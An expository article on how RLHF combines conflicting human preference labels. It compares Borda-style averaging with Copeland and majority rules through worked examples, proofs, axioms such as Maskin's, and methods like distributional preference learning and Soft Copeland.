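# Borda, Copeland and related voting rules for combining the preferences of different groups in AI alignment

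## Turning conflicting comparisons into one ranking

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their responses. People compare two or more responses to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to predict which they prefer and gives each response a score. The language model is then trained to produce responses with high scores. People often disagree, so RLHF has to combine conflicting judgments into a single score for each response. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions such as elections, has dealt with this problem since the eighteenth century, and its many rules often give different results from the same votes. Two of these rules dominate the debate over language models. The Borda count, named after the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, ranks options by their average performance against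 the others, while the Copeland rule ranks them by how many of the others each one defeats in a majority vote.

### Collecting the comparisons

Most of the comparisons used to train popular language models come from paid workers. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how a developer usually hires a data vendor, agrees with it on a long document of instructions, and receives weekly batches over perhaps six weeks, at around $500,000 for one of the smaller contracts. A worker reads a prompt and two responses and marks a point on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Training then commonly uses only which response the worker preferred, not how strongly. Some applications also show ordinary users two responses and record which one they pick, and developers add AI-generated labels. Nobody outside the companies knows the balance of human and AI labels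 used for the latest models.

Only older documents give details. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes labellers who had passed a screening test and who agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. They ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 pairs. Having a second person label each pair would double the cost, so Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, assume that a typical comparison has exactly one labeller. When several people judge the same pair, the standard practice is to keep the majority's answer, according to Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*.

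The reward model learns only from which option won each comparison. The data don't record how strongly anyone preferred the winner, and they usually don't record which labels came from the same person or the same kind of person.

### From comparisons to scores

For a given prompt, the *preference profile* records how every person in the population ranks or compares the responses. The *pairwise win rate* P(y ≻ y′) is the share of the population that prefers response y to response y′. Win rates summarize the profile, and most of the methods discussed here use only win rates.

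The reward model needs some link between scores and choices, and the usual one is the *Bradley-Terry model*. It assumes that every response has a score r(y) and that

P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, while a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the total loss over all comparisons. The loss for a comparison with winner y⁺ and loser y⁻ is log(1 + e^(−(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)))), which is large when the loser has the higher score. The language model is then trained to maximise its average reward, minus a penalty of weight λ for moving away from the starting model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal case,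 in which this training multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor proportional to e^(r(y)/λ). When λ is small, even a slight gap in reward shifts a lot of probability.

Two other models describe whole rankings. The *Plackett-Luce model* extends Bradley-Terry. A person picks a first choice with probability proportional to e^(r(y)), then makes each later choice from the remaining responses in the same way. With only two responses, it reduces to Bradley-Terry. The *Mallows model* uses a central ranking instead of scores. The probability of any other ranking shrinks by a constant factor for every pair of responses it orders differently from the central ranking.

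The three methods can agree on real data. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) fits all three to 15,000 rankings of five versions of a language model, and each method puts the versions in the same order. The Bradley-Terry scores range from 0.384 for the best version to −0.432 for the worst, which means the best would beat the worst in about 69% of direct comparisons.

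What the three have in common is a single centre, either one list of scores or one ranking, with everybody scattered around it. A *mixture model* drops that assumption. It treats the population as several groups, where group g has a share α_g of the whole and its own utilities u_g:

P(y ≻ y′) = Σ_g α_g · σ(β(u_g(y) − u_g(y′))).

The number β is the *choice sharpness*. When β is near zero, everybody answers almost at random, so all win rates are close to one half. When β is very large, each person nearly always picks the response with the higher utility, so the win rate of y over y′ is the combined size of the groups that favour y.

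Recovering the groups from the data is hard. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) proves that, for these mixtures, paired comparisons cannot identify even two groups, even when everyone's first choice is added. Rankings of four responses are enough. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a similar result for reward learning, where identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of at least three responses. Paired comparisons, the common format for preference data, are therefore poorly suited to revealing whether the data contains groups at all.

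### An example where Borda and Copeland disagree

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses the chatbot prompt "I'm struggling with a loss" to illustrate how one group of users may want a reply that affirms their faith while another wants a secular one. The example can be extended to three replies, where A is mostly practical but mentions faith in passing, B is secular, and C is a long religious meditation. Group 1, with 60% of the population, ranks them B, A, C. Group 2, with the other 40%, ranks them A, C, B.

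Only group 1 prefers B to A, so that win rate is 0.6, and the same goes for B over C. Both groups prefer A to C, so that win rate is 1.0. The two scores are

Borda(y) = Σ P(y ≻ y′), summed over all other responses y′,

Copeland(y) = the number of other responses y′ for which P(y ≻ y′) > 1/2.

| Response | Win rate against A | Win rate against B | Win rate against C | Borda score | Copeland score |
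|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.4 | 1.0 | **1.4** | 1 |
| B | 0.6 | – | 0.6 | 1.2 | **2** |
| C | 0.0 | 0.4 | – | 0.4 | 0 |

Borda puts A first and Copeland puts B first. Some authors divide the Borda sum by the number of opponents, which gives 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 and does not change the order. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses the same profile, with colours in place of replies. Three of its five voters rank blue, red, green and two rank red, green, blue. Red gets 7 Borda points, blue 6 and green 2, which are five times the figures in the table.

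The two rules give different results because only Borda takes margins into account. Copeland counts a 60–40 win and a 100–0 win as one win each. Borda adds up the shares, so A's unanimous win over C more than makes up for its narrow loss to B. C's large influence is a little odd, given that nobody ranks it first. Without C, Borda would also rank B above A, by 0.6 to 0.4.

No set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce these win rates. Under that model, odds multiply along a chain. Because B beats A at odds of 3 to 2, B should do even better than A against any third response, yet A beats C unanimously and B beats C only 60–40. A reward model will still return scores. If each pair is compared equally often and every response can take any score, the best fit puts A about 0.31 above B and 1.55 above C. It therefore predicts that 58% of people prefer A to B, when only 40% do. The resulting order,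 A, B, C, is the Borda order, and under these conditions the standard fit always ranks responses by Borda score. The later stage can then magnify the small gap between A and B. With a penalty weight λ of 0.1, it multiplies the starting model's odds of producing A rather than B by about 21.

In this profile, B is a *Condorcet winner*, a response that beats every other response by majority. Some profiles have no Condorcet winner. Suppose a third of the population ranks A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the last third C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. This loop is called a *Condorcet cycle*, and it can arise even when every individual's preferences are consistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) explains that there must be a cycle if there is no Condorcet winner, but that a winner can coexist with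 a cycle among the responses it beats.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) defines two further requirements for a voting rule in the form that the alignment literature uses. *Pareto optimality* requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the collective ranking must place it higher. In the example, the only unanimous preference is for A over C, and both Borda and Copeland rank A above C. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule returns that ranking. In the example, majorities prefer B to A, B to C and A to C, so the rule must return B, A, C, which Copeland does but Borda doesn't.

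Other rules besides Borda and Copeland can also pick different winners. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives a profile of 23 voters on which three well-known rules pick three different winners. Borda picks C. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, picks A. Ranked pairs, which resolves a cycle by dropping its narrowest majority, picks B. Copeland would give a three-way tie, because the majority preferences form a cycle in which each option wins one contest.

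### Errors, tastes and values

Whether a developer should worry about any of this depends on why people disagree. Two labellers who give opposite answers may want the same thing, and one of them may have made a mistake. In that case there is a right answer, and pooling their answers with others' helps find it. For example, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), individual labellers agreed with the researchers 72% of the time about which of two summaries was better, and the most common answer among three labellers agreed with them 77% of the time.

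A rough calculation shows that the agreement rates are consistent with either errors in judgment or real differences in preference. Suppose everyone, including the researchers, independently picks the better summary with the same probability. If any two people agree 72% of the time, each is right about 83% of the time, and a majority of three should match a researcher about 78% of the time, which is very close to the observed figure. The same arithmetic fits a population that makes no errors, but in which 17% of people on any given pair want something different from the rest. Error is a plausible explanation for summaries because people broadly share an idea of what a summary is for, but this is knowledge about the task that the labels do not contain.

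For open-ended requests, however, carelessness probably doesn't explain most disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses, and found conflicting preferences in 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. They then sorted 100 conflicts from each dataset by cause, allowing more than one cause per conflict. Errors in the responses played a part in 14% of the sampled conflicts in one dataset and 24% in the other. Response length played a part in 38% and 44%, and an ambiguous prompt in about a fifth. The samples were small, and when three of the researchers labelled causes separately, their agreement was only moderate. The results are also weaker evidence of clashing values than people sometimes claim, because some disagreements, such as those over bullet points, are matters of taste.

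A survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues provides better evidence on values. It covered 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four responses to everyday prompts, and the researchers had prepared three of the four to differ along known dimensions of value, such as secular versus traditional. Most people's choices averaged out near the middle, but in every country a substantial share leaned clearly towards each corner of the map formed by these dimensions. Because the researchers designed the responses to bring out values, the survey shows that values can drive such choices, but not how often they do in ordinary training data.

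*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some labels reflect no stable preference, because the person formed a view only when asked, or picked an answer just to move on. Such a label would count as much towards the win rate as one based on conviction, and no voting rule could filter it out afterwards.

When people disagree because they want different things, the statistical approach is no longer enough. More data can show more precisely that 60% prefer B to A, but it cannot settle which reply the chatbot should give. Ge and colleagues argue that maximum likelihood suits a population of noisy observers of one truth, and they propose judging methods by the axioms they satisfy when preferences really differ. Halpern and colleagues similarly describe reward modelling under real disagreement as a form of preference aggregation. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) point out in *Differential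 Voting* that the loss function already fixes the voting rule, so anyone who trains a single reward model on mixed data has chosen one, even without meaning to.

Voting theory fits RLHF imperfectly. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) finds that in both fields people state preferences over options and the result binds everyone, but that the fields also differ in ways that affect how the classical theorems carry over. Most obviously, a reward model must score responses that no voter has seen, whereas an election has all its candidates on the ballot.

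Voting rules can also be judged by how much utility people end up with, but this depends on how strongly people prefer one option to another, which win rates may not show. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and each group gets 1 from its favourite, which is B for group 1 and A for group 2. If group 1 gets 0.9 from A and group 2 gets 0 from B, the average utility is 0.94 for A and 0.6 for B. If group 1 instead gets 0.1 from A and group 2 gets 0.9 from B, the average is 0.46 for A and 0.96 for B. When people choose without noise, both cases produce the win rates in the table, so any rule that uses only win rates must return the same answer in both. A rule's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility of what the rule picks.

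Researchers have drawn four conclusions from this. Some defend Borda-style averaging because it favours broadly acceptable responses and takes account of the size of each win. Others want to rank responses by majority contests, using Copeland scores or a similar rule, so that a response that beats all the rest comes first. A third group objects to naming a single winner and proposes a *maximal lottery*, a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average in majority margins (the share who prefer one response minus the share who prefer the other). A fourth group thinks developers should model groups with different values separately instead of combining them into one score. In the running example, averaging gives everyone A. Majority contests and the lottery both give everyone B, and the lottery does so with certainty because B is a Condorcet winner. Separate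 models would give B to group 1 and A to group 2.

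## The case for Borda-style averaging

Borda-style averaging is already the default. The standard method of fitting scores to pairwise comparisons ranks responses by Borda score, whatever people's preferences are, provided that data is unlimited, all pairs are compared equally often and each response can be given any score.

### Why the fit follows the Borda order

The proof is short. For a single prompt, each pair of responses y and z adds this term to the loss:

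−P(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(z ≻ y) log σ(r(z) − r(y)).

Raising r(y) a little changes the term at the rate σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z), which is the win rate that the model predicts minus the real one. At the minimum these differences must cancel out over all opponents z, because otherwise a small change in r(y) would lower the loss. So for every response y,

Σ P(y ≻ z) = Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)), summed over all other responses z.

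The left side is y's Borda score, and the right side is the Borda score that the model predicts. The fitted model can therefore mispredict every pairwise win rate and still match every Borda score. In the running example, A's predicted win rates of 58% against B and 82% against C add up to 1.4, as the real ones do.

It remains to show that Borda scores and rewards put the responses in the same order. Adding one half to both sides, as if y had also tied with itself, turns the right side into f(r(y)), where f(t) = Σ σ(t − r(z)) and the sum now runs over all the responses, including y. The function f is the same for every response, and it rises with t because σ does. One response therefore has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher reward.

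If everyone prefers one response to all the others, the loss has no finite minimum, because it keeps falling as that response's score grows. Adding a small penalty on large scores fixes this. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the penalty preserves the Borda order, since it only adds another term that rises with r(y).

### From chess ratings to hidden context

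The equation is much older than language models. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published a method for rating chess players in 1929 and applied it to the 1924 New York tournament, as *Extreme Score Distributions in Countable-Outcome Round-Robin Tournaments of Equally Strong Players* (2026) recounts. Zermelo looked for the player strengths that made the full set of results most probable. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) describes his iterative procedure as still the standard way to fit the model, which Bradley and Terry rediscovered in 1952 and Ford in 1957. When everyone plays everyone else equally often, a player's Borda score is the number of points won, so Zermelo's ratings put the players in the same order as the results table.

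According to Halpern and colleagues, the early authors assumed that the results actually came from the model. In that case the Borda order matches the order of true strength, and nobody has reason to object to it. *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) came closest to the general statement. Siththaranjan and colleagues then brought it to RLHF, where the model is often false because the people making the comparisons want different things.

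They call the cause *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects a person's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. The labeller's identity is hidden context when the developer pools everyone's labels. So is the labeller's goal, or a lapse of attention.

In their example, a company trains an assistant for college applicants on its customers' feedback. Some customers would benefit greatly from hearing about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers, perhaps 80%, have high incomes and would slightly prefer to read about something else. The assistant learns to mention the grant less, which greatly harms the minority for a small benefit to the majority.

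The example is less damaging to Borda than it looks. With only two options, to mention the grant or not, a Borda score is just a win rate, so Copeland gives the same answer. No method can always recover the order of average utilities from the comparisons, because they don't record how much the grant matters to anyone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this, but they also prove that the standard fit does rank responses by average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every response independently, as simple errors of judgment might.

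Another of their results shows that Borda limits the effect of strong preferences. A response's Borda score is its average percentile, meaning the share of responses that a person likes less, averaged over people. However much someone cares about a response, they can only rank it first. This hurts the low-income students, but it also caps the influence of people with extreme preferences, and the authors warn that catering to such people could be dangerous.

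### What averaging has in its favour

Borda's defenders value its sensitivity to the size of a majority. Halpern and colleagues say this favours breadth of acceptability. Borda tends to select a compromise that no group strongly objects to, and it gives divisive responses lower scores. In the running example, everybody ranks the compromise, A, first or second, whereas 40% rank B last.

Borda also satisfies Pareto optimality when the reward model can give every response its own score. Suppose everyone prefers y to y′. Anyone who prefers y′ to a third response z then also prefers y to z, so y does at least as well as y′ against every z. Since y also beats y′ directly, its Borda score is higher. Reward models that must generalise from a limited set of features can violate Pareto optimality.

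Borda is attractive in practice because it requires no change to training. Each label counts once, and the developer doesn't need to know who gave it or collect a second label for the same pair. Averaging over many opponents also reduces the effect of an error in any single win rate. However, the developer has to train on all the labels. Halpern and colleagues point out that the common practice of keeping only the majority's answer for each pair turns the rule into Copeland.

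Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda is the only rule awarding points by position in a ranking that a developer can compute from win rates. Suppose one person ranks three responses B, A, C and another ranks them C, A, B. Every pair is tied, as it would be if the two rankings were A, B, C and C, B, A. A rule that counts only first places would give A nothing in the first case and one point in the second, so a developer can't compute it from win rates, which are the same in both. Borda gives A the same score in both cases. Copeland can also be computed from win rates, but it doesn't award points by position.

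### Maskin's axioms

The most ambitious defence of Borda comes from economics. Kenneth Arrow proved in the early 1950s that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can satisfy four conditions together. Three are mild: the method must work for every possible set of rankings, rank one option above another whenever everyone does, and have no dictator. The fourth, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, requires the collective order of two options to depend only on how people rank those two.

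Borda violates the fourth condition. Suppose group 2 in the running example changes its ranking from A, C, B to A, B, C. B's Borda score then rises from 1.2 to 1.6 and overtakes A's 1.4, even though every group still ranks A and B in the same order as before.

*Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) uses the same pair of profiles, with groups of 55% and 45%, and argues that Borda is right to switch. People usually justify Arrow's condition as a protection against spoilers, candidates who take first-place votes from a similar rival and let someone else win. C is not a spoiler, because nobody ranks it first, but its position suggests how strongly group 2 feels about A versus B. Someone who ranks C between A and B probably has a stronger preference between the two than someone who ranks C below both.

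The inference needs only the assumption that an observer cannot tell the options apart in advance. Any three utility values are then equally likely to be assigned to A, B and C in any order. If C has the middle value, the gap between A and B is the full distance from the highest value to the lowest. Otherwise, A and B are equally likely to have the top two values or the bottom two. Those two smaller gaps add up to the full one, so the gap between A and B is on average exactly twice as wide when C lies between them. The assumption suits RLHF reasonably well if all the responses are independent samples from one language model, since nothing distinguishes them beforehand.

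Maskin therefore weakens Arrow's condition so that the collective order of two options may depend on how each person ranks them and on how many other options that person places between them, but on nothing else. This still rules out both counting first places and Copeland. In the Condorcet cycle described earlier, Copeland ties all three options. If the third of the population that ranks C, A, B now moves C to last place, nobody has changed the order of A and B or the number of options between them, but Copeland puts A ahead of B, while Borda keeps them tied.

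Maskin's theorem adds several axioms that most voting methods satisfy. The method must handle every profile, treat all people and all options alike, and respond in the right direction when an option rises in someone's ranking. If separate populations produce the same strict ranking, its top option must also come first when they merge. The method must also be continuous, which roughly means that tiny changes in the population cannot reverse a clear result without passing through a tie. Only Borda meets all these requirements and the weakened condition.

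The cycle shows why Borda's points depend on position. If the method ranked A above B there, relabelling the options would also put B above C and C above A, which is impossible in a ranking. So A and B must tie. Two thirds of the population place A one position above B, and one third place B two positions above A. A two-position preference therefore offsets two one-position preferences, as it does in the Borda count. Maskin's full proof extends this weighting to every profile.

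The weak point is the comparison of preference strength between people. No single axiom states this comparison, and Maskin acknowledges that the exchange rate follows only from the axioms combined. The argument about gaps supports the two-to-one rate as an average over options that nobody can tell apart, but for a particular prompt the gap between first and third place may be trivial for one group and enormous for another. Someone who thinks a majority should win regardless of intensity also has no reason to accept the weakened condition.

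The mathematical limits are less serious. Maskin's proof assumes a continuum of voters, but *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finitely many voters, using a new axiom that limits the effect of small changes in their preferences. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) examines alternatives to Borda under the weakened independence condition. Maskin credits Gendler with a rule for three options that satisfies every axiom except the one about merging populations, so the theorem needs that axiom. It remains open whether a similar theorem holds for rules that only choose a winner. Those rules are the closer analogue of a language model that training has pushed hard towards its highest-scoring response.

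### Rejected majorities and bland answers

Maura-Rivero and colleagues object that Borda can reject a majority's first choice. They propose as a basic requirement that a response most people rank first should win, and Borda already fails this in the running example. As the number of responses grows, Borda can overrule larger majorities. Suppose a share p of the population ranks B first and A second, while everyone else ranks A first and B last. With m responses, A has the higher Borda score whenever p is less than (m − 1)/m. This threshold is two thirds for three responses and 90% for ten, so with ten responses Borda can reject one that 89% of people rank first.

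A defender can answer that this result requires a minority that ranks the majority's favourite at or near the bottom, and a rival that nearly everyone ranks near the top. Choosing the rival then protects the minority and leaves everyone else only slightly worse off. This answer is persuasive if the responses ranked in between differ meaningfully in quality, but much less so if they are eight versions of the same poor reply, because the apparent strength of the minority's objection then depends on which responses the developer happened to compare.

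Critics also worry about blandness. Broad but lukewarm approval can beat a distinctive response that many people love and others dislike. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three options:

| Option | Utility | Average utility | Borda score (average win rate, counting a tie with itself) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for the rest | **6.0** | 0.57 |
| b | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | **0.60** |
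| c | 2 for everyone | 2.0 | 0.33 |

Option a beats each of the others by 60–40 and has by far the highest average utility. Borda still ranks b first, largely because b beats c by 90–10. This result therefore cannot be justified as giving up majority support to increase welfare.

If the 60% who like a value it at 3.1 instead of 10, every comparison comes out the same, but a's average utility falls to 1.86 and b becomes the best option. Borda and majority rule each pick the best option in one of the two cases. A developer who uses Borda without knowing which case applies is betting that a response with many moderate supporters is better than one with a narrower and possibly more enthusiastic majority. The bet is reasonable when a bad answer does more harm than a dull one. It looks much worse for creative writing, where people may want something distinctive.

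### Detecting hidden disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues do not propose another voting rule. Their *distributional preference learning* (DPL) instead trains the reward model to output a range of scores for each response. One version produces a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, and predicts that y beats z with probability

Φ((μ(y) − μ(z)) / √(s(y)² + s(z)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version spreads probability over ten evenly spaced scores. More data doesn't make the spread disappear, because it represents disagreement and not a shortage of evidence.

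Single labels can reveal such a spread because a divisive response has an unusual pattern of wins and losses. In the running example, no single score for B fits its two 60–40 wins, but a very wide curve does, with a mean somewhat above A's. The mean then favours B, as the majority does, but a cautious developer who compares the low ends of the curves would choose A. The method draws the two scores independently, which is a simplification because a real person's opinions of two responses are often correlated.

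The spread also yields a measure for a whole dataset, r², which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses. Hidden context accounts for the rest. The researchers tested r² on a public Anthropic dataset in which some labellers had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The original prompts revealed which goal applied, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite goal. With the bell-curve version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The drop shows that the method detected the conflict without data on which goal each label served.

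They then tested the reward models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful. Each pair contained a safe response and a harmful one. The cautious versions of DPL judged each response by the lowest 1% of its score distribution.

| Reward model | Labels used | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
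| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Cautious DPL, bell curve | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Cautious DPL, ten scores | Both | **13.4%** | 66.2% |

The best version cut the number of harmful choices from about 47 to 25 and lowered accuracy by two percentage points. The improvement came from the caution. When the researchers used the same DPL models' average scores instead, the models chose the harmful response 30.5% and 32.1% of the time, more often than the standard model. The test also favoured the cautious approach, because the conflict was sharp, the researchers had deliberately strengthened it, and there was a clear reason to let one side veto the other. Applied to groups with different values, the same caution would penalise any response that a minority dislikes, including ones that most people love,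 which would make the blandness problem worse.

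## The case for majority contests and Copeland scores

In the running example, 60% of people prefer B to A and 60% prefer B to C, yet the standard fit favours A. A majority would therefore vote to replace A with B, but no majority would vote to replace B. The Marquis de Condorcet held that an option that beats every other in majority contests should win. Voting theorists call a rule that guarantees this *Condorcet-consistent*, a property that Copeland has and Borda lacks.

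### When an average overrides a majority

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* illustrates the dispute with 21 voters and four candidates. C beats A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7, so C is the Condorcet winner. Borda nevertheless elects B, with 44 points to C's 38, mainly because all 21 voters rank B above D. If D drops out, C wins by 24 points to 23, so B's Borda victory depends on its margin over a candidate who could not have won.

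Defenders of Borda can reply with Maskin's argument about preference strength. Of the ten voters who prefer B to C, seven place D between them, while the eleven who prefer C place nobody in between, so B's supporters may care more about the choice. A defender of majority rule can accept this and still object that the question was whether people want B or C, and eleven of 21 want C. They can also object that voters' opinions of D are poor evidence of how much the choice matters to them. The encyclopedia describes the debate as unsettled, with the philosopher Mathias Risse among those on Condorcet's side and the mathematician Donald Saari among those on Borda's.

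One obvious disadvantage of majority contests is that they can produce cycles, whereas Borda's points always add up to an order, as Barnett observes in *The French Connection*. Every Condorcet-consistent rule therefore needs a way to handle cycles. Copeland's rule counts wins and allows ties.

### Copeland RLHF

A developer can get Copeland scores out of the usual training software by changing only the labels. In the method that Xiao and colleagues call *Copeland RLHF*, several people judge each pair, the developer keeps the majority's choice, and the Bradley-Terry fit treats that choice as the only label. For one prompt, the loss is

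−Σ 1[P(y ≻ z) > 1/2] · log σ(r(y) − r(z)), summed over all ordered pairs of different responses.

The term 1[…] equals 1 if a majority prefers y to z and 0 otherwise. A 51–49 contest and a unanimous one therefore count the same in the loss.

The proof that rewards follow Copeland scores reuses the Borda proof with different inputs. Every win rate is now 0 or 1, so adding up a response's win rates gives the number of contests it wins, w(y). At a minimum of the loss,

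w(y) = Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)), summed over all other responses z.

By the same argument as for Borda scores, a response with more wins has a higher reward, and two responses with the same number of wins have equal rewards. The argument still holds if an exact tie counts as half a win for each side.

The equation has no solution, however, if one response wins every contest. With m responses, the left side for that response is m − 1, while the right side is the sum of m − 1 terms, each less than 1. No finite optimum exists, just as for a unanimous favourite under the standard fit. This is a problem because such a response is a Condorcet winner, the case that motivates the method. It also affects every profile to which pairwise majority consistency applies, since the response at the top of a majority ranking beats all the others. Xiao and colleagues start their proof from the equation for a finite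 minimum, so the proof needs to be repaired in these cases.

The remedy is again a small penalty on large scores. Adding (c/2) Σ r(y)² to the loss, with c above zero, gives it exactly one minimum, where

w(y) = Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) + c · r(y).

As before, the penalty does not change the order. In the running example, B has two wins, A one and C none. With c = 0.1, the rewards are 1.76 for B, 0 for A and −1.76 for C. With c = 0.01, they are 3.39, 0 and −3.39.

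The order is the same in both cases, but the gaps now depend on the penalty and no longer measure how popular each response is. At c = 0.1 the model predicts that 85% of people prefer B to A, when only 60% do. If the developer then trains the language model with a weight of 0.1 on the penalty for moving away from the starting model, this gap multiplies the odds of producing B rather than A by about 44 million, whereas the Borda fit multiplies the odds of producing A rather than B by about 21. A developer who switches to majority labels would probably also have to raise that weight, or the language model will almost always produce the winner.

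In return, the developer gets guarantees that Borda lacks. Xiao and colleagues prove that, when everyone has a complete ranking, Copeland satisfies pairwise majority consistency, picks the Condorcet winner when one exists, and picks any response that more than half of people rank first. Copeland also satisfies Pareto optimality, by the same argument as for Borda.

A majority vote needs several people to label each pair, and many more when the contest is close. Xiao and colleagues call this the method's chief limitation, and they point out that the method usually changes nothing on current public datasets, because each pair has only one label.

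### A majority of one

Xiao and colleagues use the same fact about the data to defend ordinary RLHF. If exactly one person labels each pair, every win rate in the dataset is 0 or 1. The standard loss and the Copeland loss are then identical, so standard RLHF satisfies pairwise majority consistency and picks a Condorcet winner whenever one exists. They suggest that this explains why RLHF works well in practice despite its failures in theory. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) repeats the result as established.

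The result is correct, apart from the missing optimum, but "majority" here means the majority of the labels in the dataset, and for each pair that is one person's answer. Nothing requires this person to agree with most of the population. In the running example, suppose that a different randomly chosen person labels each of the three pairs. Everyone prefers A to C, so only the other two labels can vary:

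| Label for A and B | Label for B and C | Probability | Order of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| B wins | B wins | 36% | B, A, C |
| B wins | C wins | 24% | three-way tie |
| A wins | B wins | 24% | A, B, C |
| A wins | C wins | 16% | A, C, B |

The population's Condorcet winner, B, comes first only 36% of the time, while A comes first 40% of the time. In the second row, the labels form a cycle, so no ranking could agree with all of them. In the other three rows, the fit agrees with every label, but it matches the population's majorities only in the first row.

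If one person labels all three pairs, the fit reproduces that person's ranking, so B comes first 60% of the time and A 40%. This is closer to how OpenAI collected data for InstructGPT, where a labeller ranked all the responses to a prompt. The fit then trivially satisfies pairwise majority consistency, because with only one voter, the majority preference is that voter's preference.

Averaged over many such datasets, the win counts equal the Borda scores. A beats B with probability 0.4 and always beats C, so A wins 1.4 contests on average, while B wins 1.2 and C wins 0.4. Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, study a method they call Copeland counting, which ranks items by how many individual comparisons they win. They prove that with enough data it recovers the items with the highest average win probability, which is the Borda criterion.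 The name is misleading because the method counts noisy individual votes rather than majority victories.

Their theorem covers the case of exactly one comparison per pair. With n items, the correct item wins with very high probability if its average win rate exceeds the runner-up's by at least 8√(log n / n). That threshold is above 1, and so impossible to meet, until n is nearly 400. Labellers usually see only a handful of responses, so chance largely decides which one wins the most comparisons.

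But training a reward model on one prompt also affects its scores for similar prompts. Suppose the data contains 1,000 rewordings of the same prompt, each with the same three replies and one label per pair, and the model gives a reply the same score under every wording. About 600 labels will then favour B over A, and about 400 will favour A. The total loss is almost exactly the ordinary loss for a 60–40 split, and the fitted scores put the replies in Borda order. The one-label theorem avoids this only by letting every prompt have its own scores, so it describes a reward model less well the better the model generalises across similar prompts.

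Xiao and colleagues call RLHF's consistency in practice "largely incidental", a by-product of paying for only one label per pair. They also show that under the same assumption RLHF can violate Pareto optimality. If the only labels record preferences for y₁ over y₂, y₂ over y₃ and y₃ over y₁, all three responses get the same reward, even though every label comparing y₁ with y₂ records a preference for y₁.

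### Soft Copeland

If most pairs have only one label, the developer cannot take a majority vote before training. An and colleagues try to build the vote into the loss instead. Let Δ be the winner's reward minus the loser's. Their *Soft Copeland* loss for a single label is

−s(Δ) + (c/2)Δ², where s(Δ) = tanh[κ(σ(Δ/τ) − 1/2)].

The score s runs between −1 and 1 and has the same sign as Δ. The parameter τ sets how wide the transition is, and κ sets how quickly the score levels off. With τ = 1 and κ = 10, a gap of 0.5 scores 0.84, and a gap of 3 scores almost exactly 1. Widening a correct gap beyond that gains almost nothing, much as Copeland gives no extra credit for a larger majority. The quadratic term keeps the gaps finite.

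An and colleagues prove two results about this loss, but neither shows that it ranks responses by Copeland score. The first is that, for a single pair, the best Δ has the same sign as the majority's preference. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss also gets a single pair right, as they note, and Borda and Copeland always agree when there are only two responses. The second is that, as s sharpens, averaging it over a response's opponents amounts to counting the response's wins minus its losses. But these wins and losses come from comparing learned rewards, not the voters' preferences. The result holds for any list of rewards, including one in Borda order, because the response with the highest reward always beats the rest.

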